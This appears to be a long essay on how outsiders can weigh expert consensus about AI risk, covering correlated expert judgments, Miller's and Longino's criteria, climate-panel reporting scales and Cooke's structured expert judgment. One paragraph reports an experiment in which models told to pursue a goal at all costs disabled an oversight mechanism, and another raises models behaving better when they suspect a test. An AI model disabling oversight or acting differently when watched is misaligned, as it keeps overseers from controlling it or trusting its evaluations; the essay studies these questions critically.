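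A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose three experts reach a view independently, and each is four times as likely to hold it if it is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds that it is true by 64. If twenty experts on the other side all follow one leader who is equally reliable, they count as one opinion and divide the odds by only four. The evidence still favours the three by 16 to 1. Goldman's example is creationism, which would not become more credible than evolutionary biology even if it had more supporters.

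Condorcet's jury theorem, the most famous argument for trusting the majority, also requires independence. If 101 experts vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it will be wrong just as often. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, points out that it is unclear how to judge whether either condition, independence or better-than-even accuracy, holds in a real case. Nobody can show that experts' judgments about AI catastrophe are more likely to be right than wrong.

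Real experts usually fall somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate a quantity, that they are equally accurate, and that any two of their errors have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. This is the same correction that applies to test prompts written from a common template. With *r* = 0.3, a hundred experts count as 100/30.7, or about three.

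Each expert's error has a part shared with the other experts and a part independent of them. Averaging cancels out the independent parts but leaves the shared part. If the shared part makes up 30% of the variance, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent experts. A panel of 100 is equivalent to 3.26. Adding another 100 from the same community would raise that to 3.29, while replacing half of the original 100 with experts from another community, whose errors are unrelated to the first group's, would raise it to 6.4.

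Measuring *r* requires comparing the experts' estimates with outcomes. For AI risk those outcomes aren't known yet, so 0.3 is only an illustration. An outsider can still look for things that would make the experts' errors correlate, such as a common teacher or a test result that they all quote.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller argues that someone who cannot check a claim independently may infer from experts' agreement that it is true when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. He says a group has a consensus when its members jointly accept a claim as the group's position, even if some of them don't believe it and a few reject it. For example, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a handful of scientists deny it.

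Luck is one rival explanation the outsider has to rule out. A group can arrive at a true claim by chance, just as someone who looks at a broken watch may happen to read the right time.

Experts can also agree on a mistaken view because of what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which something systematically misleads them and they have little chance of noticing. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall, who thought the cause was a bacterium, infected himself with it and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Miller attributes the mistake to several separate pressures. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in so acidic a place. Drug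 companies had little interest in a theory that would mean replacing continuous treatment with a single course of antibiotics.

In the ulcer case, different biases led to the same wrong answer. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks this is so unlikely that a large, uncoerced consensus indicates knowledge, as long as no shared property other than knowledge explains the agreement within any subgroup. Miller replies that people with many interests are almost bound to agree on some things by accident, and that Tucker makes such accidents look rarer than they are by requiring unanimity. If each of 100 people has an independent 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is less than 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

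Experts may also claim to agree when they don't. Miller's example is *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a report that the US National Academy of Sciences released on June 12, 1956. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement despite major disagreements about how much radiation was safe. The case comes from John Beatty, whose *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how worries about credibility and authority shaped the group's negotiations over the maximum acceptable dose. According to Miller's summary, Beatty found two reasons for hiding the disagreements. The geneticists feared that if they disagreed in public, physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

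The geneticists would have had the same motives for a joint statement whatever dose was safe, so their issuing one should have changed an outsider's view very little. She would have learned more from their separate opinions, because she could have seen how much they disagreed.

Later critics have made much harsher accusations. The panel had recommended assuming that genetic harm rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold, and its members had individually estimated how many children in later generations would suffer harm. *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015) accuses the panel of falsifying the research record to promote the no-threshold model. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences* (2022) alleges that the panel never approved the report and calls on the Academy to retract it. Beatty's explanation doesn't depend on these charges. Experts can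 stage an agreement on a true claim, so the model could be correct even if the charges are true.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. Each is a matter of degree.

Expert agreement gives an outsider reason to believe a claim only if the experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying. Otherwise they may be agreeing only on wording. At the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, delegates reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "women's empowerment" open to interpretation. Experts can still disagree about deeper questions. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they use the same mathematics, so an outsider can rely on their agreement about what it predicts.

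The consensus must also rest on different kinds of evidence that seem to agree, and the group must not have ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. If the same pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it probably isn't an artefact of one of them. Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because methods for combining evidence can give different answers and all involve judgement.

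Miller's last condition is social diversity. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and several kinds of studies support them, but it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would want the consensus to include smokers and non-smokers, as well as researchers with different financial ties. Diversity also offers some protection against biases that nobody has thought of, much as randomisation does in a drug trial.

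The philosopher Jacob Stegenga denies that diversity is necessary. As Miller reports his view, experts could get the same benefit by including all the evidence and assessing it with more rigorous methods, and too much diversity makes it harder to narrow down their interpretations. This is plausible in a field with good methods that everyone accepts. It is less useful to an outsider assessing AI risk, who can't audit the methods but can often find out who employs and pays the experts.

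Miller also thinks Goldman undervalues cooperation. Scientists who argue with each other and divide up the work depend heavily on each other, and their joint conclusion may deserve more trust than any of them would alone. Goldman's test can allow for much of this, because it credits an expert who has critically examined a colleague's reasons. How well a community's members examine each other's reasons depends on how the community treats critics, the subject of the philosopher Helen Longino's norms for scientific debate.

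### Do experts agree about AI risk?

Experts don't agree much on the probability of catastrophe. Estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI specialists and forecasters debated such risks, differed by a factor of a hundred or more. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%, and the mean was about 16%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Reporting the 5% median as what AI researchers believe would hide their disagreement, much as the geneticists hid theirs.

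The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The philosopher Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses, warns that pollsters don't check whether people understand a question in the same way, and that rephrasing it can change how much they seem to agree. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, so the result also depends on who chose to answer.

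Experts may agree more on narrower claims, so an outsider should look at each claim separately. For example, if someone claims that a given model can find serious flaws in widely used software, security researchers at rival companies can test this on the same code and see within days whether the flaws are real. They share standards for what counts as a flaw, and many would gain from showing that a competitor had exaggerated. If they agree, a good explanation is that they know whether the claim is true.

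The claim that AI could escape human control does worse on all of Miller's conditions. People worried about biological weapons and people worried about misaligned superintelligence can both support a public statement that AI is dangerous, just as the Cairo document suited governments with different views of family planning. The evidence includes theoretical arguments, historical analogies and experiments in which models misbehave. These are less independent than they seem, because researchers often design the experiments with the theoretical arguments in mind. A mistake in the theory could therefore also affect how they interpret the results.

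Agreement within the AI safety community is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, because researchers who consider the risk of catastrophe high are more likely to join that community. Suppose that 20% of all AI researchers consider the risk high, and that they are ten times as likely as the rest to go into safety work. About 71% of safety researchers will then consider the risk high. If strong new evidence doubled the share in the whole profession to 40%, the share among safety researchers would rise only to 87%.

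Self-selection into the field doesn't show that safety researchers are wrong. Some may have become worried because they studied the arguments more carefully than their colleagues did, in which case their concern reflects knowledge. Other people have to study the arguments for some other reason, such as officials whose ministry assigns them to the subject. If they usually end up more worried than they began, that is better evidence than the opinions of people who chose the field.

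Funding adds another source of correlation. A few philanthropic donors pay for much of the independent research on AI catastrophe, and they generally take the danger seriously. This can matter even if nobody falsifies anything, because donors can support the questions they find important, and researchers who conclude that the risk is negligible have less reason to apply for another grant. The cancer-drug study that Goldman cites compared two kinds of sponsor. An outsider would learn a lot from a similar comparison for AI risk, but it would need enough research by people who depend on neither safety donors nor AI companies.

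Commercial incentives mostly favour reassurance. A developer can sell a model judged "low risk", and employees who own shares profit from the sales. People who think the work could kill everyone have a strong reason not to take the job, though some take it hoping to make the technology safer. So the staff of AI companies are a selected group too, and they have access to the same internal tests and unpublished information.

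Opposing incentives can be useful to an outsider, because a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose a developer would publish a reassuring rating with probability 0.9 if the risk were low and 0.6 if it weren't. That rating multiplies the odds of low risk by only 1.5. A worrying rating, with corresponding probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, multiplies the odds against low risk by 4. On this reasoning, Anthropic's change in its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" deserves more weight than the earlier "very low" did. A finding that a feared capability was harmless would likewise be informative if it came from a researcher with safety funding.

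Developers and safety researchers do not always have opposing incentives. A company can advertise how powerful its model is by warning that it is dangerous, and it may welcome safety rules that cost smaller competitors more. If both groups say that a model has dangerous capabilities, an outsider might think that two opposed groups have converged on the truth, when each had its own reason to say so. Biases combined in this way in the ulcer case. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice can do when all the experts may have interests that don't match hers, and suggests that this is often our situation.

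The hospital administrator deciding whether to use Mythos 5.2 might find ten outside experts who endorse its rating. If all ten relied on the developer's own report, their endorsements add evidence only to the extent that they were likely to catch and report a mistake in it. She would learn more from one security team that had tested the model on another hospital's systems and had nothing to gain from the sale. Anderson would advise her to suspend judgement on the larger question of catastrophe, but she can do that without postponing her decision. Without believing or disbelieving the "low" rating, she can let the model search an isolated copy of the hospital's software, where a wrong rating would do much less harm.

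## What must a research community be like for its acceptance to count?

A claim that has survived criticism deserves more trust than one nobody has challenged, but how much more depends on who the critics were and what happened after they objected. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), bases an account of scientific objectivity on this idea. She starts from scientists' need for background assumptions to connect data to a hypothesis, since the data may show only a correlation while the hypothesis asserts a cause. People with different assumptions can therefore use the same data to support different hypotheses.

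For example, Mythos 5.2 had better sandbox results than Mythos 5.1. Someone who assumes that the model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test will interpret this as better behaviour, but someone who assumes that suspicion changes how it acts may attribute the improvement to better recognition of tests.

People rarely notice their own background assumptions, but others who don't share them might. Longino therefore thinks that criticism between people with different points of view keeps personal preferences out of accepted science. But a group can talk constantly and only spread its leader's assumptions, so she sets four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus can qualify as knowledge.

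### The four norms in AI risk assessment

A community needs publicly recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. For AI risk, this would mean a place where an outsider can challenge a developer's rating and other assessors will see the challenge. A critical blog post partly serves this purpose, but only if readers expect the people it criticises to answer.

Longino also requires uptake of criticism, which means that the community must not only tolerate dissent but change its beliefs over time in response to critics. When the blogger thezvi asked what biology result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold, uptake would have meant that Anthropic's next system card gave a number or explained why nobody can give one. An outsider could ask any group of assessors to name a claim they gave up because of a critic, and it would be a bad sign if none of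 them could.

When standards are publicly recognised, members know which criticism they have to answer and which they may ignore. Assessors would meet this norm if they agreed, before seeing the results, on what range of probabilities "low" covers and what would count as evidence that a model hides its aims. Longino allows anyone to apply the standards, including people outside the community. People can also criticise a standard, as long as they hold other standards or goals constant.

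Longino's last norm, equality of intellectual authority, is probably the hardest of the four to meet in AI. A consensus must not come from political or economic power, or from excluding people who disagree. The norm, which she later called "tempered equality", still allows people's training and record to affect how much say they have on a given matter. A virologist should have more say than a programmer about whether a laboratory protocol would work. But a developer's staff shouldn't win an argument about their own model just because nobody else can afford to run the experiment that would settle it.

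The sociologist Robert Merton had proposed a better-known set of norms in 1942: universalism (judging a claim without regard to who makes it), communal ownership of results, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. By disinterestedness he meant that scientific institutions keep self-interest in check, not that scientists have purer motives than other people. Longino's norms overlap with Merton's, but she cares more about who belongs to the community. A community could judge every claim impartially and still never question an assumption that all its members share.

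### Can a community meet all four and still be wrong?

A diverse community can still be wrong, and Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, thinks this undermines Longino's main claim. On Freedman's reading, Longino counts a theory as objective when a diverse group agrees that it meets the group's own standards. But whole communities have often accepted false theories, and those standards may be bad. Longino replies that reality corrects bad standards sooner or later, because theories built on them will fail. For example, people who use tea leaves to decide whether they have eaten will still be hungry. Freedman answers that Longino assumes this without arguing for it. Freedman still thinks diversity is worth having, but for the political reason that research then serves the needs of more people.

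Freedman asks for too much here, since nothing in science guarantees truth. She also concedes that a larger and more diverse group has a better chance of spotting an unwarranted assumption, and this matters a lot. Suppose an assessment has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each critic has a 20% chance of noticing it. If ten critics examine the assessment independently and find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 10%. If the ten think so alike that they would all notice the flaw or all miss it, the chance falls only to 44%. If nobody in the field has the training to see the flaw, the chance stays at 50% however many people look.

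Longino's reply works well for claims that other testers can check by repeating a measurement, but it is weakest for assessments that cannot yet be checked against outcomes. Hunger is quick and survivable, while an AI catastrophe might be neither. A community assessing a claim about superintelligence therefore has to find its mistakes by argument, before events reveal them.

Research on ape language shows how a research community can rely on a bad standard for years. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s taught chimpanzees and a gorilla to communicate with signs or tokens. One chimp, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers had not agreed on what would count as language, and relied on knowing it when they saw it. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to take his chimp Nim to Africa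 as an interpreter, recorded every interaction Nim had with his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated a demand for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

The field corrected itself by borrowing standards that had already proved useful elsewhere, such as counting everything and asking what chance or a simpler explanation would predict. This fits Longino's point that people can criticise one standard while relying on others. It also suggests checking whether a young field, which can't yet show that its own methods work, uses methods that have worked on questions with known answers.

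Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on AI "scheming" is repeating some of the primatologists' mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, though the models' behavior could also be described as following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues want control conditions, less reliance on anecdotes and a clearer theory of what scheming is. They say they are asking for this because they take the risk seriously.

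### Whose criticism counts?

Longino's fourth norm gives more authority to people with relevant competence, so someone must decide who is competent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose views formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. They may have been dismissing arguments they had never studied, but those concepts come from the community that is worried, and someone who finds its premises implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary. If AI safety researchers listened only to people who knew the concepts, the people they excluded would mostly be sceptics, but giving everyone an equal hearing would mean spending a lot of time on objections answered years ago.

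People also dispute which criticism is relevant. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument" against AI safety research, which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms already happening, especially to marginalised groups. A safety researcher could answer that this has no bearing on whether a catastrophe is likely. That is a fair answer if the community's goal is to estimate a probability, but a poor one if it is to advise a government on what to spend money on.

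Longino ties relevance to a community's goals, so her norms can't settle a dispute about what those goals are, such as the one in AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work conflicts with the simple view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field.

Freedman suggests deciding which kinds of diversity a research community needs by looking at who benefits from the research and who bears its burdens. For the hospital considering Mythos 5.2, that would include patients whose records could leak. They may care about failures that neither the developer nor the security team thought to count.

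People can also abuse a community's openness to criticism. In 1969 a tobacco company executive wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". The industry could keep a settled question looking open by paying for more objections, and a community that felt obliged to answer every one would never accept anything. One reply is that uptake applies to critics too. A critic who repeats an objection without addressing a good answer to it has left the discussion, and the community can stop replying. This is reasonable, but the community usually judges the quality of its own answers, so outsiders need the published exchange to check whether it judged fairly.

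### Two ways to put agreement into words

Policymakers seldom read the experts' exchanges. They read a statement of what the experts accept, and its wording can hide much disagreement, as it did with the radiation geneticists of 1956. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has a system for preventing this.

Under guidance the panel issued in 2010, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Likelihood has its own scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors generally use this scale only when they have enough confidence in the finding to give a probability.

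The panel's 2021 report on physical science shows why it helps to state likelihood and confidence separately. The panel judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of eventual warming, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. Readers therefore learn both the range and which end of it is more likely to be revised.

Applying the panel's scales would change how people report surveys about AI. The 5% median for human extinction or severe disempowerment looks like a likelihood. Anyone reporting this figure would first have to record that agreement among the researchers was low and the evidence was mostly indirect. They would probably conclude that they couldn't responsibly attach a probability.

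Reporting only what experts can agree to quantify can leave out the worst outcomes. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because the panel found no adequate published basis for a number. The panel disclosed the omission, but someone who looked only at the range would have missed the worst outcomes. Disagreement about AI is mostly about the worst outcomes, so the same rule could exclude the main subject of an AI risk assessment.

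The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 30 people wrote it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". The nominating countries include China but not the United States, where those three companies do much of their work.

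The two institutions give governments very different amounts of control. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. This makes it awkward for them to disown the text later, but it also lets oil-exporting governments argue over the wording. Bengio's writers had full discretion over their report, so governments couldn't cut anything from it, but they also don't have to stand behind it.

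The writers and advisers include people who disagree in public, which helps the report meet Longino's fourth norm. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both consider extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction, were also senior advisers. But the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. In Miller's terms, the contributors accepted the text as the group's position without having to believe it. The disclaimer is honest, but readers can't use it to find the sentences that Kapoor or Hinton would have written differently.

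Some of the executive summary's wording makes this harder. It treats a slowdown or plateau in AI progress, continued progress at current rates, and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. That covers nearly every possibility without indicating which is more likely. The writers might have agreed that there was too little evidence to choose, or they might have held firm but conflicting views. Separate ratings for evidence and agreement, like the climate panel's, would have shown which. However, the 2026 edition adds scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which should make parts of it easier to check against outcomes later.

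### What researchers have found in AI safety

Several studies examine how the AI safety community produces and accepts claims. The most detailed is probably *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which asks how the community develops and sustains itself. It covers four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, whose moral convictions are tied to its claims to knowledge. A student might join a reading group, choose a career on the community's advice, take a job at an AI company and follow the field through the community's forums, and at each step the same circle of people would supply both the ideas and the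 approval.

Navaie calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn about monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Navaie's proposed code of practice would add formal requirements for verification.

The study is limited evidence on whether the community's acceptance should count. It describes how beliefs spread in the community, which doesn't show that those beliefs are false. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to describe one community in depth and left out parallel ones such as AI ethics. Close networks, jargon and reliance on reputation are common in specialised fields, so without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety has more of them than, say, string theory. Much has also changed since the period they describe, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was a major new donor and governments had barely entered the field.

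Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51% would have been. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

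The division may be less sharp than this suggests. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The published percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counted was safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one with the other. The study therefore seems to have left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned them to a side, though they are the most likely to connect the two fields. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of safety research appears. Most importantly, people don't usually write papers with their critics, so a count of how often each side answers the other's objections would be a better measure of uptake.

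Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism whose publisher gets most of its funding from one of the donors it discusses, reports that many safety researchers publish on the forum LessWrong, where discussion is fast and detailed. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream machine-learning venues. Most presumably just lacked the time, but one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. For Longino, that answer would be close to an admission of failure.

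Transformer also reports a former OpenAI employee's account of policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers before publication, mostly to check how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that is right, the public record is skewed before any outside critic sees it. This testimony deserves some caution because it concerns one company and comes from people who have left, one of them anonymous.

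The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is better news because people inside the field made it publicly and addressed specific experiments. It now matters whether later papers on scheming include the control conditions they asked for.

### When an AI system does part of the work

All of this assumes that the members of the community are people. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this assumption is no longer safe. No scientist in a large team can check everything her colleagues do, and often she lacks the expertise to try. She has to trust that they were honest and careful and made acceptable value judgments. By trust Koskinen means more than reliance. A climber relies on a rope, but the rope can't betray her by breaking, because only someone who can answer for their actions can betray her.

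An astronomer who doesn't understand her telescope can trust the engineers who do. But the computations in many machine-learning systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, even the developers, so the chain of trust never reaches a person who understands the instrument. Koskinen's example is a printed patch of colours that makes image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers could exploit the classifiers' weakness without fully knowing why the patch worked.

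Koskinen considers two possible solutions. The first is for scientists to rely on an opaque system because tests show that it gives reliable results. She accepts that many already do this, but it leaves nobody responsible for the choices built into the system. The second is to treat the scientist and the system as a single agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. But the scientist can't monitor the system's part of the work. A scientist would notice if the system mistook a seagull for a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

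Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen replies that scientists must give a public justification for their claims that others can examine, whatever went on in their heads. An opaque system's output may not have such a justification. Her argument therefore doesn't apply when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means.

Uwe Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), responds that developers can be responsible for systems they don't fully understand, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable in purely human science too. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample from scientific practice. Scientists rely on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody can explain everything it learned.

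AlphaFold2 is a strong example because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. AI risk assessors can make similar checks on some of the work they give to AI systems. If a language model sorts 100,000 outputs into harmful and harmless, people can label a few thousand themselves and see how often it agrees with them. A named assessor can then take responsibility for choosing the model and checking the sample. She still can't answer for how the model separated harmful from harmless in the cases she didn't see, and what counts as harmful is partly a question of values.

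The model's success on one task is also a poor reason to use it for another. Lee (2026) warns that scientists have often used markers of credibility out of context, for purposes they didn't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. A grader that agrees with people about obvious insults may be useless for deciding whether a model is hiding its aims.

Nobody can assemble a sample of overall risk ratings known to be correct. If an AI system weighs the evidence and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, that conclusion can't be checked the way a prediction about a protein can be checked in a laboratory. People can still use the system to propose threats or look for gaps in the argument, because they can examine what it finds. But somebody has to be able to explain the final judgement in public and answer its critics.

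## Can assessors be tested without waiting for the outcome?

An assessor can explain a judgement in public, answer every critic and still be wrong. People normally check judgements against events, but these events haven't happened yet, so researchers have looked for substitutes. They ask experts questions whose answers an examiner already knows, score forecasts of nearer events, reward people for how their answers relate to other people's, or hide a fault in a system and see who finds it. A good score on any of these tests is useful only if people who do well on the test also do well on the real question.

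### When does practice make judgement reliable?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the mistakes of expert intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds and couldn't say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice at learning those cues, with good feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events generally don't. An expert's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

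Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. AI forecasters could have the reverse problem. If safeguards prevent an attack, the forecasters may wrongly conclude that they overestimated the risk.

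Even real expertise is often patchy, or "fractionated" in Kahneman and Klein's term. They mention auditors, who may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

Risk assessors mostly write out arguments instead of relying on intuition, but someone still has to turn the argument into a number or a word like "low". Nobody has practiced doing this with feedback for the loss of control over superintelligent machines. An examiner can therefore only measure an assessor's skill at other tasks, so it matters how similar those tasks are to this one.

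### Cooke's seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, has been tested more than the other substitutes. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the study's questions along with roughly ten seed questions from the same field. The examiner knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

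For each question the expert gives three numbers: her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The examiner then compares these probabilities, *p*ₖ, with the share of true answers that fell in each band, *s*ₖ:

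*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

*N* is the number of seed questions, and an empty band adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, *T* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a number drawn from that distribution is at least as large as *T*. A score near zero means that a well-calibrated expert would almost never do this badly.

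Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and three true values fall below her range, three above it and two in each middle band. Then *T* = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.0, and her score is about 0.002. She was 90% sure of each range, but six of the ten missed the true value. A colleague has five true values in each middle band and none outside. His *T* is 20 × [2 × 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.1, and he scores about 0.55. The best possible score with ten questions is about 0.83, for one true value in each outer band and four in each middle band. He scores lower than that because his ranges look slightly too wide.

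An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score. For each question, the examiner takes an interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that interval that band *k* covers, the information score is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ), averaged over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, narrowing the quantiles from 30, 50 and 70 to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score from 0.55 to 1.15.

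An expert's weight is calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off, with the weights then scaled to sum to one. If the overconfident expert always gives narrower ranges than her colleague, the colleague gets about 99% of the weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that this imbalance is deliberate. Information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by being precise. The analyst often chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

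### Does a good score on some questions predict good answers to others?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point out that analysts rarely observe the answers to a study's main questions, which is why they need experts. Colson and Cooke therefore validated the model on the seed questions, whose answers are known. They calculated the experts' weights from some of these questions and tested the weighted forecast on the rest. By their preferred measure, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies.

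*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about two in ten million. But the gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 on the test questions, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the stated range could reasonably prefer equal weights.

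The same paper tests whether experts differ in any lasting way. Cooke and his co-authors repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. Instead, the two differed at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion. This matters for transfer, because a skill that didn't persist from one seed question to the next wouldn't persist on a harder one.

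*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) summarises the main criticisms of performance weighting. Clemen found that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated forecasts than equal weights, and Lin and Cheng found little difference between the two. Bolger and Rowe argued that ten seed questions are too few, since detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a clinical trial on motor neurone disease, Williams, Wilson and Wilson found that a rival method, in which experts discuss their estimates and agree on a joint answer, did best.

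Cooke and his supporters have answers to most of these criticisms. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the large body of public data on expert performance. Cooke concedes that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts, but argues that the differences within panels are usually gross. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

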